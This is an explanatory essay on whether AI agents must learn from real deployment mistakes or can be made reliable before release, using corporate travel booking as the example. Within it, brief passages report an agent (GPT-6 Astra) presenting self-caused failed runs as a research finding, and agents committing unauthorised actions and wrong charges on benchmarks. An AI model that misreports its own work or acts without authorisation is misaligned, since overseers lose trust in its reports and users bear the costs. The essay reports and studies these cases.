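# Must AI agents learn from real-world mistakes, or can they be made ready for a job in advance?

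## What it takes to make an AI agent ready for a job

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as clicking, writing files or sending messages. Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with software that carries out the actions the text describes. An agent can do well in its developer's tests and still fail too often for anyone to trust it with the work. Some researchers expect the missing reliability to come only from deployment, meaning use on real work, where the agent's actions have real consequences, while others think developers can supply most of it beforehand.

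Booking business travel is one example of a job for an AI agent. The work is ordinary, mistakes cost money, and companies have begun to sell the service. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) reports that American Express Global Business Travel launched an integration with Anthropic's assistant Claude in July 2026. The job is less forgiving than it looks, because a traveller may ask vaguely for a trip to New York but the agent has to produce an exact itinerary. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," said Andrew Jordan of Travelport, a firm that connects airlines and hotels to booking platforms, in *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek series presented by the consultancy Cognizant (Mills, 2026).

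### From text to the first booking

The agent starts out as a language model that has not been trained for any job. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in the text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. The text includes a great deal about travel, such as fare rules, airport codes and complaints about missed connections. A pretrained model can therefore explain what a non-refundable fare is, but it is much less useful for buying one. Given a request for a ticket, it may continue with a second traveller's request, because such requests often appear together on web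 forums.

The next stage is imitation learning. Experienced travel agents record themselves at work, and each recording, or demonstration, pairs what was on the screen with what the expert did. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action in that situation, often with the same penalty as before, applied to clicks and form entries instead of words. The model learns to search first, then check the policy, confirm the traveller's name against the passport, and pay last, but it has still never seen the result of one of its own actions.

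To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers build a simulated copy of its workplace. For an agent that books flights, the simulation has an invented airline with invented seats, and a second language model plays the traveller. The agent attempts a booking, a grading program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. A thousand copies of the agent can attempt the same booking from the same starting point, and their mistakes don't affect any real travellers.

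But the grading program has to be correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. It included only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Researchers use τ-bench to test agents, so a wrong answer key makes the measurement inaccurate. In a training environment, the same error would do more harm, because the agent would learn to make the wrong booking reliably.

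Then the developer releases the agent, and on its first day an employee writes that she needs to be in New York on Tuesday afternoon, within company policy. Mills gives "within company policy" as an example of an ambiguity that someone must resolve before a reservation can go through, because it doesn't specify whose policy or which of its restrictions apply. The agent searches, chooses, fills in her details and pays. It could have backed out of any step before the payment at no cost. Conditions may also have changed since training ended. Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that by November 2026 United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. A practice copy of United's website from before the ban would not include it. Jordan suggests that the hardest part of the work is dealing with unexpected disruptions, such as a delayed or rerouted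 flight.

Suppose the agent books a hotel for an employee, and the employee's manager objects because the firm has a contract with a different chain. Her correction becomes part of the model's input, and the agent will probably book the right chain for the rest of that conversation. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The effect ends with the conversation unless the agent saves a note about the contract, which the surrounding software can add to the input next time. To change the weights, the developer has to train the model further, which commonly means a new version for every customer. Lasting improvement from experience after release is called continual learning, whether it comes from notes or from training. A mistake on real work (a deployment error) improves the agent beyond that conversation only if the lesson is retained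 in one of these ways.

### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds, including under changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Developers usually publish an average success rate over a set of test tasks, which isn't enough on its own to determine reliability.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes two ways an agent could have 70% accuracy. It could succeed every time on 70% of tasks and never on the rest, or it could fail unpredictably on any given task 30% of the time. None of the agent benchmarks that his group at Princeton examined distinguishes between the two cases.

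| | Agent A: 7 tasks in 10 always succeed, 3 never do | Agent B: every task succeeds 7 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five attempts at a task | 70% | 99.8% |
| Five successes in five attempts at a task | 70% | 16.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The figures for Agent B assume that its attempts are independent, so the probability of five successes in a row is 0.7⁵. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails on any given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

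If Agent A handles simple return flights but fails on trips with several stops, an employer can give it the return flights and keep a person for the rest. Somebody has to know which trips belong to which group, and that is harder in travel than in a benchmark because the same trip seldom comes up twice. The employer can't divide the work this way with Agent B, but Agent B nearly always succeeds eventually. With a cheap and accurate check on each result, the employer could let it try again until the booking is right. This works for a draft itinerary but not for a non-refundable ticket.

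Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as only one part of reliability, using categories borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They also measure robustness (whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety, by which they mean only how much harm its failures do. A careful employer might try tests like theirs. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and field names. A booking agent that handles "cancel my Thursday flight" but fails on "I won't be flying on Thursday after all" has a robustness problem that an ordinary test would miss. Across the 15 models they tested, reliability had risen much less than accuracy over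 two years of releases.

### A failure rate an employer would accept

An AI agent is ready for a job when its failure rate is low enough for an employer to accept, given how bad a failure would be. No employer demands a failure rate of zero, and human travel agents also make mistakes.

The simplest version of this is a break-even calculation. Let *S* be what the firm saves when the agent books a trip correctly, *C* what it loses when the agent gets the trip wrong, and *f* the failure rate. The agent saves the firm money overall when (1 − *f*)*S* is greater than *fC*, or equivalently when *f* is below *S*/(*S* + *C*). The failure rate the firm can accept from the same agent therefore depends on what its mistakes cost. With invented but plausible figures, if each correct booking saves $15 and each mistake costs $15 to fix, the agent could fail half the time and the firm would break even. If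 the typical mistake is a wasted ticket at $285, the limit falls to 5%. If it is a missed meeting that costs the firm $14,985, the limit is one failure in a thousand.

An acceptable average can also hide a rare disaster. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any worsening of it as a separate, hard limit. In their τ-bench runs, high-severity violations were rare, and the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. Such errors matter for a travel firm because, according to Mills, mistakes in handling refunds can expose a company to significant regulatory penalties.

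The employer can also change *C* instead of *f*, most obviously by having a person approve each booking before payment. A failure then takes only a minute of the reviewer's time, provided the reviewer notices it, but the reviewing also reduces the saving. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to production. "Ready" therefore means ready for a particular job under particular supervision, and the disagreement over real-world mistakes is sharpest for unattended agents.

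### Where agents stand in late 2026

AI agents already have most of the necessary capability. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, all of which are similar to booking a trip. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the company reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, which took about 40 minutes on each task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Astra's score is very close to the 70% in the example, but it doesn't show whether Astra is more like Agent A or Agent B.

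Agents have gone further in software engineering. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, grades software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the human completion time of tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but did not take the exact number literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,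 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for measuring capability, but a travel manager would not consider an agent that succeeds only half the time.

Agents look less ready when graders apply an employer's standard. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the verdict as "not yet". The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for each task, but an agent can score 65% on every task without finishing any. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set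 the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees.

Eleven tasks from one office are a small sample. The exception was a basic charting task, which Epoch had dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. That success rate is enough for charts, presumably because a colleague can quickly see that a chart is wrong and ask for another.

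### Whether mistakes are necessary, and how many

The current dispute over how to close the remaining gap dates from April 2025, when Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* how to make agents ready for work such as booking travel. Narayanan expected that agents would have to do much of their learning in deployment, while Cotra thought that practice on games, code and simulated work might carry over well enough to make most of that deployment learning unnecessary.

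This question has two parts, which people often argue about as one. The first is whether an agent can get below the failure rate its employer would accept before it makes any mistakes on real work. If it can't, the second is how many of those mistakes it needs to make, and the possible answers vary enormously. A travel company could get through 40 botched bookings in a pilot with a few patient clients and some refunds. If the agent needed 40,000, the company would have to find many more clients willing to have their trips disrupted while the agent learned.

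## The case that agents must learn from real use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can turn AI methods into dependable products. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, and the enormous number of games it lost along the way harmed no one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that agents can't learn most high-stakes work this way.

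### Errors as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the methods have improved quickly. They describe this progress as a ladder on which each rung reduces the work a programmer has to do for a new task. For example, machine learning replaced hand-written rules with training examples, and large language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. But they don't see this trend in high-stakes applications that are hard to simulate and where errors have serious consequences, which is a reason not to assume that agents will eventually do every job without further work.

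If nobody can build a good enough copy of the work, the agent has to practise on the work itself. Mistakes there can hurt people, so the developer starts with a small release, studies what went wrong, improves the agent and releases it a little more widely. Each round produces better data for the next, much as AlphaZero's games did. But anyone with enough computers can run another million chess games overnight, while safety limits how much each real-world release can grow from the last. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through this process.

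A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the limit works. Suppose a travel company is willing to lose $2,850 in each round of a trial, and each wrong booking costs $285, so a round ends after ten failures. If the agent gets one booking in ten wrong, the round lasts about 100 trips. If a later version gets one in a hundred wrong, the round lasts about 1,000 trips but still produces only ten failures. In general, with a budget *B* per round, a cost *C* per error and a failure rate *f*, a round lasts for *B*/(*fC*) trips and produces *B*/*C* errors to learn from, whatever the failure rate.

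If ten failures were enough to halve the failure rate each time, seven rounds would take the agent from one failure in ten to less than one in a thousand. The agent would make about 70 wrong bookings over 12,700 trips, which a large travel company could get through quickly. A car company can't accept ten fatal crashes per round, so it has to begin with far more supervision and expand far more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that booking travel is much less consequential than driving, though mistakes are still costly enough to make learning from real experience difficult. The two decades that self-driving cars needed are therefore a poor guide to how long travel-booking agents will take.

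Customers can add a further delay. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, points out that a new product has few users at first, and they take a long time to build the track record that would persuade others. The developer also learns less from a small group of users. Narayanan puts the case for learning from use bluntly in the slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing."

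The consequences of errors do help to explain which agents people found useful first. In 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that agents for online research were more useful than shopping agents, because a research agent produces text and doesn't take costly actions in the world. Ignoring a bad paragraph takes a user less effort than returning the wrong shoes.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even if one company could tolerate many mistakes, an agent at another company might not learn much from them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning employees have it but nobody has written it down in a form a model could learn from. Staff at a travel desk may know that one client's lawyers always fly home the night before a holiday, whatever the policy recommends. Because such knowledge varies, the loop of release, mistakes and improvement will have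 to run in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive records with an AI company, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it.

Repeating the loop could by itself turn 40 botched bookings into 40,000, if the agent needs 40 errors at each of 1,000 client companies.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalls a biologist telling him that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for this would be easy. Patel thinks the reply misses what makes human workers valuable, which is that they don't need a separate training pipeline for each small task. He argues that it isn't worth building one for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, then another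 for the next small task in the same laboratory.

Patel also expects the lessons from deployment to run out gradually. The first 1,000 copies of a consulting agent would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would meet anything important that the others had missed. That is plausible for lessons that apply to every client, but less so for the habits of a particular client, which only the copies working there would see.

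Because some knowledge is unwritten, an agent still has something to learn when it arrives, but it doesn't necessarily have to learn by making mistakes. A new employee on the travel desk finds out about the lawyers by asking or by looking through last year's bookings, and an agent could do both. Exceptions are harder to learn this way when nobody thinks to mention them until somebody gets one wrong.

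In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra suggested that developers were writing extensive code for edge cases because agents couldn't learn them by trial and error in the real world. He replied that agents can learn to handle edge cases, but that the learning will often have to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". He also said a long delay between capability and reliability was the most likely outcome but "not logically required".

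He named several results that would count against his view. One was strong transfer, where training on games greatly improves an agent's performance on open-ended tasks. Another was a truly convincing simulation. A third was any real-world skill that a developer had built mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Even a reliable shopping agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would count. Companies now sell agents that book flights, but a product launch doesn't show how often the agent gets the booking right, or how much real use it needed first. The speed limit is a prediction about how good simulation and transfer will become, and experiments could prove it wrong.

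### Tasks that cannot be replayed

Patel makes a separate argument based on how reinforcement learning works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he asks why agents had improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding and mathematics, even though computer use is easy to grade, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't. He allows for other causes, such as a shortage of visual training data and the size of video, which takes up about a million tokens an hour. But he thinks people underrate the need for a task to be "grindable", or replayable, which means developers can restart it from the same point and run many attempts in parallel.

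A developer can replay a coding task by giving a thousand copies of an agent the same software project with the same missing feature. Suppose 30 of them succeed, and nearly all of those 30 read the error log before changing anything. Training can then make that step more likely. Without the comparison between attempts, the score would be of little use. Learning whether one attempt succeeded provides at most one bit of information, and the agent may have taken several hundred actions that could each explain the result.

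A lawsuit ends in a verdict, but the verdict may come two years after the case began, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening statement. Patel makes the same point about starting a business and helping a candidate win an election. The agent has to act outside the data centre, the result takes months or years, and nobody can repeat the events thousands of times with small variations to find out what worked.

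Replays matter so much because models learn very little from each attempt. Patel describes current models as a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, a figure best read as a rough order of magnitude. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and suspects that developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data.

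Patel sets out a reply from optimists about current training. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so wasteful training hardly matters if the finished model learns quickly from its current input. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps the model's input could hold six months of work. Patel is sceptical, citing a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, they are unlikely to carry over from office exercises to building a company. The remark is thin evidence, and he admits he may be reading too much into it.

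A bigger difficulty is that slow learning is as much of a problem in deployment as in training. An agent that needs thousands of attempts at the same trial won't get them in a real court either. Patel's argument therefore shows that current training methods will struggle with such work wherever the practice takes place. He largely accepts this, and treats sample efficiency and learning on the job as connected problems, because one workplace supplies so little data. He argues for real use because the most valuable information, including what customers want and which mistakes the model tends to make, appears only there. He estimates that developers use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, and the models currently learn almost nothing from it.

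By Patel's distinction, booking travel is one of the easier tasks for agents to learn. Developers can build copies of the websites for agents to practice on, since a shop like Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout, and an airline presumably would too. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can write accurate copies itself. By his reasoning, the hard parts of the job would be those with late and ambiguous results, such as keeping a client happy enough to renew its contract next year.

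### Must developers choose between teaching and learning?

AI developers buy practice environments from a supply chain of companies so that their models can learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In his December 2025 essay, Patel observes that humans don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't imminent. By AGI, he means roughly AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge work.

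Learning on the job comes in degrees, and an agent that learns slowly benefits a great deal from a good start. An agent must also be good enough at the start for someone to deploy it. A firm that breaks even at a 5% failure rate loses money on any agent that fails more often, so it would lose money on a talented novice until the novice's failure rate fell to 5%. Airline pilots learn far more from an hour of practice than any current model does, and airlines still train them in simulators before they carry passengers.

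Patel considers the objection that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, before release, than to have it learned again in every company. He grants this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on the particular company. One reader replied under the essay that the deployed copies of a model could learn as a group even if each copy learned badly. The copies would discover which skills they lacked, build practice environments for them, and retrain. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a human, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the group could still learn a new job sooner. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

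In that arrangement, the developer uses mistakes on real work to decide what to teach next, then teaches it in simulation. By June 2026, Patel himself was also describing a mix of the two, in which training on checkable tasks makes an agent competent enough to start getting real experience, and learning on the job then extends its skills.

The dilemma is also about AGI, which a travel company doesn't need. It needs an agent that can book trips, and a finite list of skills might be enough for that even if no model ever learns as a human does. The remaining argument is that developers wouldn't pay to teach models PowerPoint in advance if they expected them to learn it on the job. That's a fair point, but developers might pay for the training simply because customers will pay for the result this year.

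### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make the much broader claim that future agents will have to learn mainly from experience, which they define as data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They argue that AI is running out of human data good enough to improve it, and that imitation can't take it far beyond human knowledge anyway. They want an agent's experience to continue for years, as a person's does, instead of ending with each conversation.

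Silver and Sutton also want to change what counts as success. Developers often train models on human judgements made before anyone has seen an action's consequences. An expert might read a cake recipe and decide whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on what people think of the cake after eating it. They call this a grounded reward, and argue that without one an agent can never discover a method that its human judges underrate. Similarly, an AI travel agent would be rewarded for getting the traveller to the meeting rather than for producing an itinerary that a reviewer likes.

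However, experience in this sense doesn't have to come from deployment. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs created by humans, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. None of this experience involved a customer, so AlphaProof supports preparing agents before release at least as well as it supports learning from real use. The essay's link to real use comes from a different observation, that earlier agents mastered games in simulation but never moved on to open-ended problems without precisely defined rewards. Silver and Sutton agree that the pace is limited when an agent has to learn from physical events, and they suggest that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI improving itself.

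Their argument is also mostly about exceeding human ability. They write that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human skills "to a competent level". That level would satisfy most travel managers if the agent reached it every time.

Sutton has since given a reason to think that no practice world will ever be enough. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, explained their "big world hypothesis". It holds that no agent can come close to matching the complexity of the world, if only because so many other agents live in it. An agent therefore has to rely on crude approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton called any simulation of the world "microscopic" and said that no synthetic data could capture, for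 example, other people's thoughts. The simulated traveller in a practice environment is played by a language model, so it can't capture a real traveller's thoughts either.

The interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers must have built the simulator, found where it differed from the road, and corrected it, probably several times. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator from experience and correct it without engineers. But his answer implies that a simulator can work if people keep checking it against reality. It also doesn't have to capture the whole world. A simulator for booking travel only has to be accurate about the things that would otherwise push the agent's failure rate above what the employer accepts, and the number of such things doesn't depend on the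 size of the world.

The forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that even very capable AI will err at the edge of its ability. This seems likely if employers treat agents as they treat people, giving harder work to whoever did well on the last job. An agent that reliably books return flights would soon be asked to organise a conference for 300 people. But if its employer only has it book return flights, the work stays well within its ability, and the agent could have been ready for that job on its first day.

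### How the position has changed

Patel now expects learning on the job to arrive sooner than he once did. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he compared correcting a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and leave notes for the next. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference was one of degree, since AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each correction, but is improving at both. In December 2025, Patel still thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Six months later, he described a possible future in which experience from deployment would be the main source of improvement by the end of 2027.

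Javed is more open to training before release than the interview's title suggests. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he told Sequoia Capital. But he objects to freezing the model's weights once people start using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion, but they now give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their forecast of slow impact didn't depend on AI progress stalling. They thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and said that the limits outside the technology would hold even if it came. By November 2026 they were treating progress towards it as something to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and made this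 progress the first question on its agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

That is a different claim from the one about learning. A company could own a reliable booking agent and still take years to reorganise its travel department, and the delay would not show whether the agent had needed real mistakes to become reliable. Kapoor and colleagues make a more relevant claim, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. If the gap is real, it affects the work that is hardest to practise in advance, because developers have no simple way to score it.

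The same article asks what prevents drug developers from doing more testing in computer simulations. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had named drug testing as an area where the social cost of experiments puts a hard limit on how fast AI can gain new knowledge.

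## The case that agents can be prepared before release

Ajeya Cotra responded to the speed limit in an April 2025 discussion with Narayanan about the gap between capability and reliability. She thought agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two general skills: noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and learning without a huge supply of examples. She disagreed that they already had the skills they needed and only lacked long practice in each job. Models were already better than people at some specific tasks, such as coding, but worse at both of these general skills. Once they reached human level at them, she argued, developers might not need to "grind out reliability through massive data collection".

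### Noticing mistakes in time

People who are good at their jobs still often make slips, but they catch many of them. A travel agent who types 12 June instead of 21 June may see the wrong weekday on the next screen and go back. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI agent takes 50 steps to book a trip and slips on 1% of them. If every slip spoils the booking, the agent fails on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ of trips, or about 40%. If it catches nine in ten slips before it pays, the failure rate drops to about 5%, and if it catches 99 in 100, to about 0.5%, even though it still makes just as many slips. Checking a screen against a customer's request is much the same work in travel, insurance and payroll, so getting better at it could lower the failure rate in all three.

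In March 2026, Cotra described METR's results on 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. METR usually ran an agent six times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four tasks in every run, ten in some runs but not all, and five in none. If it could have recognized its bad runs and started again, it might have handled 14 tasks dependably rather than just four. A booking agent could start again in this way only before it had paid.

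Narayanan had a toy example that points the other way. He played rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, the model suggested that he must be skilled at reading robot minds. It had missed that players in a chat take turns. The later o3-mini recognised that he was choosing moves to counter its own but still got confused about the turns. Narayanan's intuition was that better reasoning wouldn't make up for a poor grasp of the situation, though he said an experiment could change his mind.

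Those models are long out of date, but the difficulty is real. However carefully an agent checks an itinerary against the travel policy, it won't discover that the client's New York office has moved to New Jersey. This is why Cotra's argument also depends on agents learning from very little data, so that one correction, or one remark from a colleague, is enough.

There is also some evidence that better models are not automatically more reliable. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary on an updated version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, notes that some aspects of reliability did not improve at all as models advanced. GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as unauthorised actions, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. This is consistent with Cotra's statement that the skills behind reliability were lagging, and it suggests that developers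 will have to work on those skills directly.

### Ten million games and 10,000 cases

Cotra guessed that AI companies would add error checking to their unreliable agents, train them to notice and fix their own mistakes, and then use reinforcement learning in as many areas as possible. She suggested the companies would hope that skills would transfer, so that after perhaps ten million practice runs on various video games, an agent would need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine learning engineer.

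This is a conjecture, since Cotra said "maybe" and did not derive the figures from any experiment. But the difference between the figures matters, because no law firm could supply ten million cases, while a large one might have 10,000 in its files. The examples also don't all have to be the agent's mistakes, since many could be cases that it handled correctly or records of human lawyers at work.

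Cotra hoped for a different outcome from the one she argued for. She described a range of possibilities, from one brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to billions of data points for each job. She hoped the truth lay near the data-heavy end, because the harms from AI would then appear in smaller forms first, with many chances to respond. Narayanan agreed that companies were following the strategy she described, since some executives had said so, but thought the companies had been forced to put more effort into products than they had hoped.

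Neither Narayanan nor Cotra knew of a good way to measure progress. To test whether a model can learn something from a few examples, testers must be sure it didn't already know it, and outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language absent from that data. Cotra had seen such an experiment and found it unsatisfying because the model didn't become fluent.

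Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the history of language models gives him reason for optimism. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and what it learned didn't carry over well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had taught it to. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic doesn't try to build practice environments that cover every skill, just as it didn't try to show earlier models every possible sentence.

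The comparison is encouraging, but the internet already contained writing about nearly everything, while developers have to build each practice environment. If they build them mostly for tasks that are easy to grade, the collection may be too narrow to prepare agents for other kinds of work. Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

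### Slow learning as a number that can change

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that self-driving cars took decades to develop, while teenagers learn to drive in months, because AI learns much less from each example. The group expects this sample efficiency to improve as developers gain computing power and better algorithms, and as AI helps with its own development. It sees no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level, because people themselves differ enormously in how much teaching they need.

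That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two decades are unavoidable. But a travel company can't use it to predict when agents will learn faster, and Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. The group also goes too far when it attributes the whole speed limit to sample efficiency. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves a particular visa problem. An agent that needs only one example will still have to wait, on average, 10,000 trips to see it. To handle that first case, the agent would have to do what a human travel agent does, which is reason from general knowledge and phone the consulate.

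Computing power can replace some real experience, at least in games. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing model. He writes that it would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours with an Atari game new to both. But for each step in the real game, the model plays dozens of simulated games. Patel imagines future agents that build practice versions of a particular user's work and rehearse in them, an idea he calls dreaming. He considers it much more speculative, because the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

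### Training an agent like a new employee

In *The real AI deploys itself* (2025), the AI researcher David Krueger goes further than Cotra. He accepts that the need for real-world experience will hold current kinds of AI back for the foreseeable future. His argument is about "real AI", his term for a system at least as good as top human scientists at learning from a few experiments. A company could train such a system as it trains a person, by having it shadow staff and talk to them about their work, without anyone having to build a special practice environment. The developer could also pass whatever one copy learned to all the others, which is impossible with human trainees.

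Much of this follows from the definition, since a system that learns as well as the best people will learn a job as quickly as they do. The argument doesn't establish whether training before release can produce such a system. A reader of the essay replied that a "Kinda Fake AI", meaning current AI plus another year of progress, would come well before the real one. Fitting it into each company would take a lot of work, but large companies would find that work worthwhile. Copying can also spread mistakes. If one copy wrongly concludes that a client never wants refundable tickets, every copy may start buying the wrong tickets.

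Amodei thinks existing methods provide something like on-the-job training. A programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can take in the code as input. He told Patel that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Patel objected that code is unusual because it is a written record of the work, which few other jobs leave.

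Travel booking falls in between, because a travel desk has past bookings, policies and emails but often no record of the reasons for a decision. If a job produced about 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, an input of one million tokens would hold about 33 working days, and six months would need nearly four million. Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. He said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for AI to match a country of geniuses, and would in any case get most of the way, but he was not certain. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but he also said that computer use still had to pass "a point of reliability" before agents could take over a job such as video editing.

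Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more modest case in a 2025 reply to Patel. He argued that learning on the job, as Patel describes it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Patel had complained that models did a mediocre job of editing his transcripts and never got better. Lambert replied that hardly anyone gives a model the material a colleague would have. He had never tried giving a model everything he had published in his newsletter, though by one model's estimate it came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's input. He expected products to manage such material better in 2026, and models to use it well enough in 2027 that they would seem to learn quickly. In his view, AI systems would keep learning, but not in the way people do.

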